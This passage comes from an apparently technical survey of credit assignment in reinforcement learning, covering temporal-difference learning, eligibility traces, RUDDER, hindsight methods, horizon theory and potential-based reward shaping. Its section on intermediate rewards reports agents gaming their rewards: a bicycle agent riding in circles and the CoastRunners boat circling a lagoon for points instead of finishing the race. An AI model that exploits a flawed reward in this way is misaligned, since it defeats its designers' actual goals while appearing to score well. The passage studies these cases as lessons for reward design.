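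Arjona-Medina and colleagues argue from such shrinking updates that temporal-difference learning needs exponentially more updates as the delay grows, if the agent takes random routes. They say the number grows more slowly when the route is always the same. However, their proof gives only the size of the first update, and later ones are larger. On this chain, the first state's value reaches 0.5 after about 500 episodes, and a chain twice as long would take only about twice as many.

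Temporal-difference learning is much slower than Monte Carlo learning here, but its targets are less noisy. With the coin tosses added, each update to the first state includes one new toss instead of 49. This helps little on a single chain, because both methods end up averaging the same tosses, but it helps much more when routes merge. Suppose two chess openings lead to the same position, and the agent has played one ten times and the other a thousand times. Monte Carlo learning estimates the rare opening's value from its ten games, while temporal-difference learning uses the value of the shared position, which it has learned from all 1,010.

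The disadvantage is bias, because each update relies on an estimate that may be wrong. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019) point out in *Hindsight Credit Assignment* that this is especially harmful when the agent can't see everything that matters. For example, suppose an agent can pick up a key before walking down a long corridor to a locked door. If the corridor looks the same either way, the agent learns a single value for it, which is halfway between success and failure when it takes the key half the time. It then passes this value back to both choices, so taking the key seems no better than leaving it.

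### Settings between the two

An algorithm can also count several real rewards before it relies on an estimate. The *n*-step return is

r_t + γ r_{t+1} + … + γ^{n−1} r_{t+n−1} + γ^n v(s_{t+n})

With *n* = 10, information moves back ten states per episode and reaches the start of the chain in the fifth.

Eligibility traces give a smoother compromise. The algorithm stores a number, e(s), for each state. It adds 1 to this number when the agent visits the state and multiplies it by γλ at every later step, where λ is a setting between 0 and 1. Each prediction error δ then updates all the states at once:

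v(s) ← v(s) + α δ e(s)

An eligibility trace works much like the synaptic trace in the brain, with the prediction error in the role of dopamine. An error *k* steps after a visit to a state changes that state's value (γλ)^k times as much as an immediate error of the same size would. Setting λ to 0 gives one-step learning, and setting it to 1 gives Monte Carlo learning.

The table shows how these methods perform on the chain without coin tosses, with a learning rate of 0.1.

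| Method | Episode in which the first state's value first changes | Size of that change | Episodes until the value reaches 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 1 | 0.1 | 7 |
| Trace with λ = 0.9 | 1 | 0.0006 | About 55 |
| 10-step return | 5 | 0.00001 | 47 |
| One-step | 50 | 10^−50 | About 500 |

Algorithms that train a policy usually need advantages rather than values. Generalised advantage estimation, the subject of *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015), adds up the prediction errors that follow an action, with the same decaying weights:

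advantage estimate = δ_t + γλ δ_{t+1} + (γλ)² δ_{t+2} + …

If λ is 1, the intermediate value estimates cancel, which leaves the full return minus the value of the starting state.

### How far back credit reaches

Designers often set the discount factor γ to 0.99 and the trace parameter λ to 0.95. Credit then halves about every 11 steps, and only about 0.2 per cent is left after 100 steps. Discounting alone reduces a reward 1,000 steps away to about 0.00004 of its size.

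The two parameters impose different limits. λ limits how far back a surprise can directly affect credit, but an agent with accurate value estimates doesn't need it to reach far. When the agent repairing the web shop discovers the double conversion at step 12, the discovery gets credit at once if the agent's value estimate rises then, but only about 10 per cent of the credit if the estimate doesn't rise until the tests pass at step 50.

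A low γ changes the agent's goal, so better predictions wouldn't help. Suppose an agent can have a reward of 1 now or a reward of 10 after 300 steps. With γ = 0.99, the larger reward is worth only 0.49 to the agent now, so it takes the smaller one even if it can predict both perfectly. With γ = 0.995, the larger reward is worth 2.2, so the agent waits. A low λ, by contrast, can make it harder to learn which act caused an outcome.

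Designers accept this drawback partly because distant rewards add noise. Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019) explain in *Optimizing agent behavior over long time scales by transporting value* that discounting is a deliberate choice to accept bias in order to reduce variance. It limits the agent to a time scale of roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, or 100 steps for γ = 0.99. Discounting also makes value learning more stable. As Pignatelli and colleagues explain, each full round of updates to the expected values multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the estimates converge on the correct values. This guarantee disappears when γ is 1, although the estimates can still converge in tasks that always end.

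Hung and colleagues used two versions of a simulated task to show what an agent with a short horizon cannot learn. In the easier version, the agent saw a coloured square, collected apples for 30 seconds and then had to choose the matching square from four. An agent with γ = 0.96 could learn this, although its time scale was under two seconds. It had to remember the square, but the reward came just after the choice that earned it.

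In the harder version, the agent had to find the square before the apples appeared, and the reward for finding it came only about 450 steps later. With γ = 0.96, that reward would be worth about a hundred-millionth of its size when the agent decided whether to look. Agents with γ close to 1 learned to look when the apples were worth nothing. When the apples were worth a point each and their number varied, agents with γ = 0.998 learned more slowly. Designers therefore need a γ high enough for the later reward to affect the agent's choice, but setting it too close to 1 can make the behaviour hard to learn.

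### Adjusting the policy directly

Policy-gradient methods change the probabilities of actions without necessarily estimating any values. After an episode, the basic version changes the parameters of the policy, θ, in proportion to

Σ_t ∇_θ log π(a_t | s_t) × G_t

Here π(a_t | s_t) is the probability the policy gave to the action the agent took, and ∇_θ log π is the direction to change the parameters to make that action more likely. When the only reward comes at the end and γ is 1, every action in the episode gets the same score, including useless ones such as the web shop agent's edit to an unrelated file.

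Scoring every action by the game's final result works on average, because actions that don't affect the result are equally common in wins and losses. Suppose a game has two moves. The agent opens with A or B, each half the time, and wins 60 per cent of games after A and 40 per cent after B. It then plays X or Y, and this choice doesn't affect the result. If each move scores +0.5 in a win and −0.5 in a loss, A averages +0.1 and B averages −0.1, while X and Y both average zero.

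More generally, suppose part of the score, *b*, doesn't depend on which action the agent took. Its average effect on the policy is

Σ_a π(a | s) ∇ log π(a | s) × b = b ∇ Σ_a π(a | s) = b ∇ 1 = 0

The probabilities of all the actions add up to 1, so anything that raises them all equally has no overall effect. Designers can therefore subtract a baseline, usually the estimated value of the state, from the return without changing the average update. This can make individual updates much less noisy.

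The average becomes clear only after many episodes. In the game above, each score is ±0.5, so after 100 games that opened with A, A's average score of 0.1 has a standard error of about 0.05. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) likewise notes that such coarse credit is right on average but varies so much that an agent needs a great deal of experience to learn from it.

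Hung and colleagues worked out how much unrelated rewards add to this problem. For an action whose consequence comes after a distracting period, they found that

signal-to-noise ratio ≈ S / (C × V + N)

where S is the squared size of the average update, V is the variance of the rewards in the distracting period, N is the noise that would exist without that period, and C doesn't depend on the rewards. When V is large, doubling it halves the ratio. Training on twice as many episodes at a time restores the ratio, but also doubles the amount of experience that each update needs.

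### Methods that jump the gap

Traces and discounting give more credit to recent actions whether or not they mattered. Harutyunyan and colleagues call time a reasonable stand-in for cause and effect, but say an algorithm could learn a better one. Several methods try to find the actions that mattered, however long ago the agent took them.

To assign credit, reinforcement learning algorithms have to measure something other than value. Pignatelli and colleagues give the example of an agent whose first move decides whether it will succeed. After the right first move, every later action has a high value because success is already certain, but none deserves credit, since any other action would have done just as well. Pignatelli and colleagues describe a trade-off between how informative a measure is and how easy it is to learn. Action values are relatively easy to learn but reflect only correlations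 between actions and outcomes. Measures of causal influence are more reliable when the task changes, but an agent can rarely learn them from observation alone.

**RUDDER**, by Arjona-Medina and colleagues, first trains a network with memory to predict an episode's final return at every step. Each step then gets a reward equal to the change in the prediction. If the predicted chance of repairing the web shop rises from 0.2 to 0.7 when the agent discovers the fault, the agent gets an immediate reward of 0.5 for the discovery. These new rewards replace the old one, and a final correction makes them add up to the original return, so the best policy stays the same. With perfect predictions, the expected future reward is always zero, and the agent only has to learn the average immediate reward for each action.

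If the final screen of a game shows the score, the network could predict the return from that screen and ignore the action that earned the points. Arjona-Medina and colleagues therefore gave it the differences between successive screens. They also warn that the method can produce spurious rewards, and that the network takes extra time to train and has trouble with very long sequences.

RUDDER worked best on small tasks that its developers designed to be hard for other methods. In one, the agent had to move towards a bomb to defuse it, although every step towards the bomb cost a small penalty and every step away from it earned a small reward. RUDDER learned significantly faster than the alternatives at every delay tested, and its lead grew with the delay. The developers also added it to a standard policy-gradient algorithm and tested it on 52 Atari video games. It reached a higher final score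 in 29 games and a lower one in 23, which could easily be chance. Scores improved considerably in four games that they had selected for their delayed rewards, but there were only three training runs per game.

Later methods divide the return in simpler ways. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes one that gives every step an equal share, much like the split Minsky considered. Another method trains a model so that the rewards it assigns to a random selection of steps predict the return of the whole episode.

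**Hindsight credit assignment** starts from an outcome and asks whether it makes an earlier action more likely. Suppose an agent takes a shortcut 10 per cent of the time, but 30 per cent of the episodes that reach the goal began with the shortcut. By Bayes' rule, the agent is three times as likely to reach the goal after taking the shortcut as it is on average. Harutyunyan and colleagues use this ratio to weight later rewards:

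q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[Σ_k γ^k × h(a | s, s_k) / π(a | s) × r_k]

Here s_k is the state *k* steps later, r_k is the reward there, and h(a | s, s_k) is the probability that the agent took action *a* in state *s*, given that it later reached s_k. If the action made no difference, the ratio is 1, and the later reward cancels out of the advantage. The agent can also learn about actions it didn't take. When it reaches the goal by the long route, the reward is multiplied by 3 in the estimate for the shortcut and by about 0.78 in the estimate for the long route.

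The agent first has to learn h by predicting its past actions from where it ended up. It also has to learn the immediate reward for each action. Predicting a past action is an ordinary classification problem, and it is often easier than predicting the future because an action can lead to many states, while only a few actions explain a given state. The agent still needs enough examples, and *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lists learning these probabilities from limited data as an open problem.

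Harutyunyan and colleagues tested the method on tiny problems. In one, the first choice determined the final reward, but all the states in between looked alike. Temporal-difference learning failed, as with the key and the corridor. Monte Carlo learning succeeded but did worse when the researchers added random rewards along the way. Hindsight credit based on the final state performed best with this noise. A version based on the total return did no better than the ordinary method, because the return included the noise.

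The method loses its advantage if later states contain a complete record of earlier actions, as they do for a language model whose state is all the text so far. Because the agent's action can be identified from that record whether or not it mattered, the probability h is 1 for the action the agent took and 0 for the others, and the update becomes the basic policy gradient.

**Counterfactual contribution analysis** is meant to avoid this by assigning credit based on the reward rather than the whole state. Alexander Meulemans and colleagues proposed it in 2023 in *Would I have gotten that reward?*, as cited in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026). Suppose an agent can reach a treasure through a muddy door or a clean one. Its boots later show which door it used, so a method based on the final state gives credit to that door, and these errors cancel only over many episodes. A method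 based on the treasure can learn that the agent would have got it either way. The agent first has to learn how likely each action is, given the rewarding outcome that followed, and someone has to decide which outcomes count as the same.

*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* uses hindsight to remove the effects of luck. If a football player scores with a strong wind behind her, her kick should not get credit for the wind's help. The method subtracts a baseline that accounts for later information, such as the wind. The agent has to learn which later events reflect luck rather than its own action, because a baseline that depends on the action would bias the result.

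In **temporal value transport**, the method of Hung and colleagues, the agent stores what happens at each step and learns to retrieve the memories that help it predict reward or choose an action. When it retrieves an old memory strongly enough, the algorithm increases the reward at the remembered step by part of the value the agent now expects. If the agent recalls the coloured square while choosing its match, finding the square gets credit directly, regardless of the apples in between. This resembles Lieberman's explanation of marking, in which food prompts a rat to search its memory for the choice that earned it.

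The agent must already have learned to use a memory before it can pass value back to it. In the harder colour-matching task, it first has to find the square by chance and learn to choose the match. Hung and colleagues report that the method solved tasks with delays that standard algorithms could not solve, but they acknowledge that parts of the method are heuristic. Harutyunyan and colleagues note that the method is biased, and Arjona-Medina and colleagues add that it may change which policy is best. An agent that often recalls an irrelevant event could learn to seek that event out.

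### Learning values over thousands of steps

*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) tested whether more data and larger networks could make these methods unnecessary. The experiments used offline reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns from a fixed set of recordings. There were four difficult simulated robot tasks, including one that involved moving eight cubes into position. Even with up to a billion recorded steps per task, about 1,000 times the usual amount, none of the four standard methods tested solved all the tasks, and all four failed completely with the cubes. A network up to 35 times larger helped on some tasks but did not solve the problem.

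Researchers suspected that small errors build up when each value is estimated from the next, and tested this on simulated combination locks with 256 to 4,096 states. In each state, the agent had to choose the correct one of two actions, and a mistake sent it back to the start. The researchers compared one-step learning with a version that used 64-step returns. In the longest lock, information has to pass through 4,096 updates with one-step learning but only 64 with the longer returns. One-step learning's performance fell faster than the 64-step version's as the lock grew longer, and its value errors increased with distance from the goal.

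Both versions had similar prediction errors, but the values learned by the one-step version were much further from the truth. Prediction errors measure only whether neighbouring values are consistent. If each of 1,000 values is wrong by 0.01 relative to the next, and all the errors go the same way, the first value is wrong by 10. A designer who monitors only the prediction error could miss an error of this size.

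Longer returns also improved results on many of the robot tasks. Other tasks required a shorter horizon for the policy, and Park and colleagues shortened it by using one network to choose an intermediate goal and another to choose the actions to reach it. Their method, SHARSA, shortened both horizons and was the only one to make meaningful progress on all four tasks, though no method mastered them all.

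Shortening the horizon also has drawbacks. A 64-step return from a recording depends on what the recorded robot did next. If the robot made an excellent first move and then dropped the cube, the drop lowers the first move's estimated value, even though a better policy wouldn't have dropped the cube. Park and colleagues acknowledge that such methods assume the recorded behaviour is nearly optimal over short stretches. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that shortening the horizon can also discard information an algorithm needs to identify the best policy, which more data of the same kind can't restore. It isn't yet clear for which tasks and recordings a shorter horizon is safe.

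## What does a longer horizon cost in principle?

A task with more steps can be harder to learn because the agent may almost never reach a reward, its other actions may add noise, each result may carry little information, or the records may not show what caused the result. More data helps with most of these problems, but not if the records leave out the cause.

### Finding a reward at all

Suppose a task consists of *H* choices between two actions, and only one sequence of choices earns a reward. An agent that chooses at random finds that sequence with probability 2^(−H) on each attempt. With 20 choices, it succeeds about once in a million attempts, and with 50, about once in 10^15. Every attempt before the first success scores 0, so even a perfect method of assigning credit has no information about which choices were better.

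The number of attempts needed depends on how good the agent is at the start. An agent that makes each choice correctly 90 per cent of the time gets all 50 choices right about once in 194 attempts, which is manageable. With 500 choices, it succeeds about once in 10^23 attempts.

The number of attempts needed also depends on what the agent can see. If a wrong choice leads to a visible dead end, each failure reveals one correct choice, so an agent that explores systematically needs at most 21 attempts to complete a sequence of 20 choices. If nothing visible changes until the end, no strategy beats trying the sequences one by one.

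### Noise from the other steps

Once the agent earns some rewards, the algorithm has to separate the effect of one action from everything else in the episode. Suppose one step in *T* is decisive, and the right action there raises the return by Δ. Each of the other T − 1 steps adds an independent random reward with variance σ². Independent variances add up, so the return has a variance of (T − 1)σ² even when the decisive action stays the same. If the algorithm compares *n* episodes that contain the right action with *n* that don't, the difference between their average returns has a standard error of

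√(2(T − 1)σ²/n)

For this to be half of Δ, *n* must be 8(T − 1)σ²/Δ². If σ and Δ are both 1, a 10-step task requires 72 episodes of each kind and a 100-step task requires 792.

A single pass-or-fail score is different, because its variance can't exceed 1/4 however long the task is. Suppose the agent repairing the web shop passes 70 per cent of the time when it discovers the double conversion and 20 per cent of the time when it doesn't. With about six attempts of each kind, the difference in pass rates is two standard errors, whether an attempt takes 50 steps or 5,000.

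But the algorithm has to test every step, because the one that matters isn't known in advance. Among 50 candidates, roughly one useless step would look this good by luck, and among 5,000, more than a hundred would. With 24 attempts of each kind, the real difference grows to four standard errors, and probably none of the 5,000 useless steps would match it. Searching a hundred times as many steps therefore takes only about four times as much data.

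Policy-gradient training doesn't search like this, because it gives every step the same score. Every step adds noise to the update, and only the decisive one also adds signal. If the noise is similar and independent at each step, its total variance grows in proportion to *T* while the signal stays the same. *From Reasoning to Agentic* estimates on this basis that with 100 turns and a pass-or-fail reward, the signal-to-noise ratio per action is roughly 100 times worse than with one turn. The calculation actually describes the whole update, not the estimated credit for one action. But a neural network uses the same parameters at every step, so noise from the other steps also affects its behaviour at the decisive one.

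### How much information a result carries

If an agent passes with probability *p*, each result carries on average

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

A pass/fail result gives the most information, an average of 1 bit per attempt, when the agent passes 50 per cent of the time. If the task is so hard that the agent passes only 1 per cent of the time, the average falls to about 0.08 bits, because a pass gives 6.6 bits but happens once in 100 attempts, while each failure gives only 0.0145 bits. The average is also about 0.08 bits if the task is so easy that the agent passes 99 per cent of the time.

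Identifying one decisive step among 50 equally likely candidates takes 5.6 bits of information. That requires at least 6 attempts at a 50 per cent pass rate and at least about 70 at 1 per cent. A longer task usually requires more attempts, because there are more candidates and the agent passes less often.

This limit applies only to the reward. An error message may carry hundreds of bits, and although the basic policy gradient uses only the reward, an algorithm that learns which messages usually precede a pass can use that extra information.

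### When the records don't show the cause

*From Reasoning to Agentic* proves that if something affects both the agent's action and the result but is missing from the log, even unlimited data may not show whether the action helped or did harm. Suppose an agent managing a website can either refresh a page or continue. A warning light is red half the time and green otherwise, and the agent refreshes on red and continues on green. Every attempt succeeds, but the log contains only the agent's text, its action and the result, not the light.

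Two different worlds would produce exactly this log:

| | Refresh on red | Continue on red | Refresh on green | Continue on green | Average effect of refreshing on the pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World A | Works | Fails | Works | Works | +0.5 |
| World B | Works | Works | Fails | Works | −0.5 |

In World A, refreshing always works and continuing works half the time. In World B, it is the other way round. The agent never tries the combinations that would tell the worlds apart, so it can't know whether refreshing helps or hurts.

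Researchers can measure an action's effect by restoring the situation just before the choice and trying both the action and an alternative. If both branches then continue with the same policy, horizon and checker, the average difference between their returns is an unbiased estimate of the effect. The effect depends on the alternative, so refreshing might look valuable compared with doing nothing but worthless compared with restarting the server.

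The restored situation has to include everything that could affect the outcome. The survey distinguishes between feeding the same text back into the model, resuming the model's exact internal state and restoring the outside environment. If the agent has deleted a file, feeding back the text won't recover it. The survey also recommends repeating identical branches to measure how much their results vary.

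Logs can be enough on their own if they record everything that affects both the choice and the result, and if the agent sometimes tried each action in each situation. Adding the warning light to the log wouldn't be enough here, because the agent never continues on red.

This problem can arise in a task with only one step. A longer task gives more chances for something important to happen outside the log, and restoring every step takes a lot of work. For example, trying eight continuations from each of 50 steps takes 400 extra partial attempts.

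### Long tasks with a limited total reward

In 2018 Nan Jiang and Alekh Agarwal posed the open problem of whether an agent needs more episodes to learn a longer task if the total reward per episode can't exceed 1. Without this limit, a longer task could seem harder simply because its total reward could be larger. They conjectured that the number of episodes must grow as some power of the horizon, as it did for every algorithm then known.

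Ruosong Wang and colleagues refuted the conjecture in 2020 with an algorithm that needs a number of episodes that grows only with the logarithm of the horizon. Zihan Zhang, Xiangyang Ji and Simon Du later achieved similar growth with much less computation. Theorists call these bounds "horizon-free", although some still depend on the logarithm of the horizon.

Such bounds are possible partly because a limited total reward also limits the total uncertainty. If the return always lies between 0 and 1, its variance is at most 1/4, and the variance contributed by all the steps can't add up to more than that. In a 1,000-step task, a few steps can contribute a lot of variance or many can contribute a little, but they can't all contribute a lot.

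The bounds assume a fixed number of states, the same rules at every step, rewards that the agent sees as they arrive, and deliberate exploration. They also count episodes rather than steps, so an episode ten times longer still takes ten times as long to run. If a language model's state is all the text so far, it never returns to an earlier state, and the number of possible states grows exponentially with the length of the text. The bounds therefore show that a long horizon alone doesn't make a task hard, but they don't show that long tasks are easy for language models.

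### Learning from totals alone

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, studied how much worse an algorithm does when its data include only the total reward for each episode. Their method fits a function that assigns a reward to every step, so that each episode's rewards add up to the recorded total. It then uses this function to fill in the missing step rewards and runs an ordinary offline algorithm.

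Wrong step rewards can add up to the right total, but the errors are harmless if they cancel out for every possible journey. Suppose vans drive from a depot to a bridge by one of ten routes and from the bridge to a shop by one of ten others, and the firm records only total journey times. A model could add five minutes to every first leg and subtract five from every second leg, and its total for every journey would stay the same.

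If the model instead added five minutes to only one of the first legs, the error would show up in the totals, because vans on that route go on to the shop in many different ways. The firm can therefore predict times for journeys that no van has made. Jia and colleagues prove a general version of this argument, in which a state that many episodes pass through corresponds to the bridge.

They show that the error in a policy's estimated value is at most of the order of

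H^(3/2) × √(C log(|R|/δ)/n)

*n* is the number of recorded episodes, |R| is the number of candidate reward functions, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. *C* measures coverage, as the largest ratio between how often the policy takes an action in a given situation and how often the recordings contain that action there. For the same accuracy, *n* has to grow as H³, so a task twice as long may need eight times as many episodes. Outcome rewards are then as good as step rewards up to polynomial factors, meaning that the extra data they need grows as a power of the horizon, not exponentially.

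The recordings need to cover individual situations rather than whole episodes. Suppose a recorded agent chose at random between two actions at each of 50 steps, and a new policy always chooses the first. If earlier choices don't affect later situations, the new policy takes the first action twice as often at each step as the recorded agent did, so *C* is 2, even though it produces its full sequence of 50 actions 2^50 times as often.

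Ren and Xie (2026) showed in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* that, with good coverage and step rewards of up to 1, learning a policy within ε of the best in a task of *H* steps takes about H⁴/ε² episodes if only each episode's total reward is known. The known minimum with step rewards is about H³/ε². Their hardest example has only one state per step and two actions, so the extra factor of *H* comes from seeing the sum of the *H* rewards instead of each one. This is compatible with the horizon-free bounds because here the total reward can be as large as *H* and a longer task has more states.

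Guo (2026) claims in *The Deterministic Horizon* that the gap between outcome and step supervision is of order n/log n, where *n* is the length of a chain of reasoning. The claim comes from a doctoral thesis that proposes sixteen limits on AI systems, and it needs independent checking. Even if it is right, the gap fits within the polynomial factors that Jia and colleagues allow.

An agent that gathers its own data also has to explore. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, show that it can do so using only final results, with a number of episodes that grows as H³ multiplied by a measure of coverage. But the agent can't safely learn the rewards first and explore afterwards, because wrong reward estimates may keep it away from the situations that would correct them. The paper's algorithm therefore estimates rewards and values together.

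Chen and colleagues also constructed a two-step task in which the number of episodes needed with outcome rewards grows exponentially with *d*, the number of parameters in the reward function. With step rewards, it grows only as about *d*². A final reward can therefore be a poor substitute for step rewards even when there is hardly any delay.

### When the effect of an early step fades

*The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion about learning from final results. Suppose a product passes through many stages of manufacture, each with a 5 per cent chance of spoiling good work and a 5 per cent chance of repairing flawed work. The more stages follow an early mistake, the less the final inspection reveals about it.

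Emadi measures how easily an observer could distinguish a good step from a bad one. This starts at Δ² just after step *t*, and each later step multiplies it by at most η, a number below 1. By the end it is at most η^(H−t) Δ². In the manufacturing example, η is (1 − 2 × 0.05)², or 0.81. Judging step *t* from final results alone takes at least about 1/(η^(H−t) Δ²) results, so *n* results can reach back at most about

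ln(nΔ²)/ln(1/η) steps

With Δ² = 0.1 and a million results, this critical horizon is about 110 steps when η = 0.9 and about 32 when η = 0.7. Doubling the number of results adds only 6.6 steps when η = 0.9.

A checkpoint partway through a task shortens the distance from earlier steps to their next test. If η is the same at every step, evenly spaced checkpoints are best for the step that is hardest to judge. Emadi gives the example of a 50-stage chip factory with 10,000 tested wafers and Δ² = 0.2. With η = 0.85, the final test can judge stages up to about 47 back, so the factory needs a checkpoint. With η = 0.9, the limit is 72 stages, and the final test may be enough. The number of checkpoints has to grow at least as fast as H/log H to keep the amount of data needed from growing exponentially as tasks get longer.

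Another option is to run several attempts from the same point. Emadi argues that this soon stops helping, because the results tend to agree. If their correlation is ρ, *W* attempts are worth only W/(1 + (W − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.2, even 500 attempts are worth about 5. A test on school maths problems found a correlation of about 0.49 between a language model's attempts. However, attempts sampled independently from the same text are uncorrelated once that text is fixed. Their results may agree because some starting points are easier than others, but many attempts can still give an accurate value for any one starting point.

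The evidence for the critical horizon itself comes from simulated chains with a known η. The simulations confirm the mathematics but don't show that language models lose information at a steady rate.

A step whose effect fades also matters less to the result. With η = 0.9 and Δ² = 0.1, a step 110 steps from the end can change the chance of success by at most about 0.05 percentage points, so an agent that can't judge this step loses almost nothing in measured success. Being unable to judge the step is more serious if the designer cares about the step itself. For example, a flawed argument in a proof is still flawed even if a later mistake cancels its effect on the result.

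### Which assumption separates the results

Emadi attributes the disagreement with Jia and colleagues to coverage. Jia and colleagues' guarantee requires *C* to stay reasonably small, but Emadi argues that *C* grows exponentially in long processes where any step may fail. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that this problem applies to a language model that adds each token to its state. The model's final state contains the whole episode, so covering every state means covering every episode.

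In the example with 50 choices, treating the full history as the state raises *C* from 2 to 2^50. If the recorded agent made the right choice 90 per cent of the time, *C* would be only 194. Starting with a capable model therefore improves coverage for the same reason that it makes exploration easier.

Emadi's theorem, however, assumes that η is below 1 and that the learner judges a step from final results alone. It does not assume poor coverage. In the manufacturing example, good and flawed work are both common at every stage, so coverage can be good even though η is 0.81. The guarantee of Jia and colleagues can then apply, because their learner also uses the recorded states between the step and the result. It can learn how each stage affects the next without detecting the first stage's effect in the final inspection. An algorithm can avoid the exponential growth in data this way only if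 situations recur and it makes use of the recurrence.

### When every step has to succeed

Jia and colleagues assume that the total is a sum of step rewards. Without that assumption, good coverage may not be enough. Ren and Xie also considered tasks that pass only if every step succeeds, so the result is the product of the step rewards. They found that learning such a task from recorded results can take on the order of 2^H episodes, even when *C* is at most 2.

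Suppose we have recordings of an agent that chose at random between a right and a wrong action at each of 50 steps. If the recordings included a reward for each step, one episode would reveal every right action, because a failure at any step would show that the other action was right. If they gave only the total number of successful steps, several hundred episodes would probably be enough. But if they showed only whether all 50 steps succeeded, almost every episode would be a failure, with no indication of which steps went wrong.

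A designer might therefore prefer to reward the number of correct steps, but this is a different goal. Emadi points out that an agent with 99 per cent accuracy at each of 100 steps gets 99 right on average but all 100 right only 37 per cent of the time. In a sample of 50 language-model solutions to maths problems, 16 per cent had mostly correct steps but a wrong answer.

Many real tasks allow more mistakes than this worst case. The web shop agent reversed its useless edit and still passed. Being able to repair mistakes makes success more likely, so the agent gets more rewards to learn from. But the more reliably later steps repair mistakes, the less the agent can learn about its early steps from the final result.

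## When do intermediate rewards help, and when do they change what is learned?

If an agent rarely completes a task, its designer can also reward it for making progress. These step rewards come sooner and more often than an outcome reward. But the agent then learns to maximise the total of all its rewards, and the policy that earns the most for progress may never finish the task.

### Two agents that went round in circles

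In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. Learning only to balance did not require intermediate rewards. In a Danish magazine article, *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?*, Randløv (1998) describes an agent whose only feedback was a punishment each time the bicycle fell over. After about 500 falls on average, it could keep the bicycle up for 1,000 seconds.

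An agent is less likely to learn to reach a distant goal by accident, so Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded theirs for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. In a passage quoted in Klassen's *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), they report that the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. On each lap it earned a reward while heading towards the goal and lost nothing while heading away.

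OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a similar failure in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players score points by hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. It still scored 20 per cent more than human players on average, so the score was a misleading measure of success, as the good colour was for Stagner and Zentall's pigeons.

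The two failures have different causes. Randløv and Alstrøm gave the bicycle agent a badly designed bonus for progress, and a better bonus could have fixed the problem. OpenAI trained the boat agent on the game's own score and assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. DeepMind (2020) describes the game's targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy, but the game did not directly reward progress around the course, so the boat agent needed a different measure of success.

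### Rewarding the change in a score

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to add step rewards without changing which policy is best. The designer gives every state a score, Φ(s), called its potential. It might be higher the closer the agent is to the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it gets the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

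Without discounting, the intermediate reward is the change in the score. The agent gains by approaching the goal and loses the same amount by moving away again.

Over an episode of *T* steps, the extra rewards add up to

F_0 + γF_1 + … + γ^{T−1}F_{T−1} = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)

The potentials in between cancel. For example, the first step adds γΦ(s_1) and the second subtracts it. If the final state has a potential of 0, the total is −Φ(s_0), which the agent's actions cannot change.

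Klassen illustrates the difference with a bicycle on a line of four positions leading to a goal. The bicycle loses 1 point for each move between positions and earns 100 for moving from the last position to the goal. The table compares riding straight to the goal with making detours first, each one extra move forward and one back.

| Extra reward | Straight to the goal | One detour | 100 detours |
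|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97 | 95 | −103 |
| 3 points for each move forward | 106 | 107 | 206 |
| 3 points for each move forward, −3 for each move back | 106 | 104 | −94 |

With the simple bonus, each detour raises the bicycle's total by 1 point, so it scores highest by never reaching the goal. The potential-based reward adds the same 9 points to every route that reaches the goal, so a detour still lowers the total by 2 points.

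The proof uses the Bellman equation, which defines the value of an action in terms of the best action that can follow it. If each action leads to one known state, the equation is q*(s, a) = r + γ max q*(s′, a′). Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides and rearranging gives

q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = [r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + γ max [q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′)]

The first bracket is the reward with shaping, so q* − Φ satisfies the Bellman equation for the shaped task and gives the correct action values there. Subtracting Φ(s) lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so the best action is still the best. If actions have uncertain results, the same steps work with averages. The value of any other policy also falls by Φ(s), so a nearly optimal policy remains nearly optimal.

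Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward may lead to a worse policy unless the designer knows more about the task. A simple bonus can still be safe. In Klassen's example, a bonus of 1 point per forward move would be safe because a detour loses 2 points, but the designer has to know the size of that loss.

The potential of the final state also matters. Suppose a designer sets the web shop agent's potential to the share of ten visible tests that its code passes. If the agent submits code that passes eight and the final potential stays at 0.8, the agent keeps a reward for unfinished work. Setting the final potential to 0 cancels this reward.

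A correct potential can also produce rewards that look wrong. With γ = 0.99, an agent that stands still in a state with a potential of −10 gets 0.1 at every step. Over an endless episode, this adds up to a discounted total of 10, the same total it would get from shaping by walking to a goal with a potential of 0, so standing still gives it no advantage. But if the designer trains the agent with a lower discount factor than the one in the formula, the totals no longer match and the guarantee fails.

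### Why the guarantee does not mean faster learning

The theorem covers which policy is best, not how quickly an agent will find it. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011) compares two agents that learn action values from prediction errors. One gets potential-based rewards, while the other instead starts with Φ(s) added to its value for every action in each state s. Given the same experiences, both agents change their values by the same amount at every update, because the second agent's starting values contribute γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to its prediction error.

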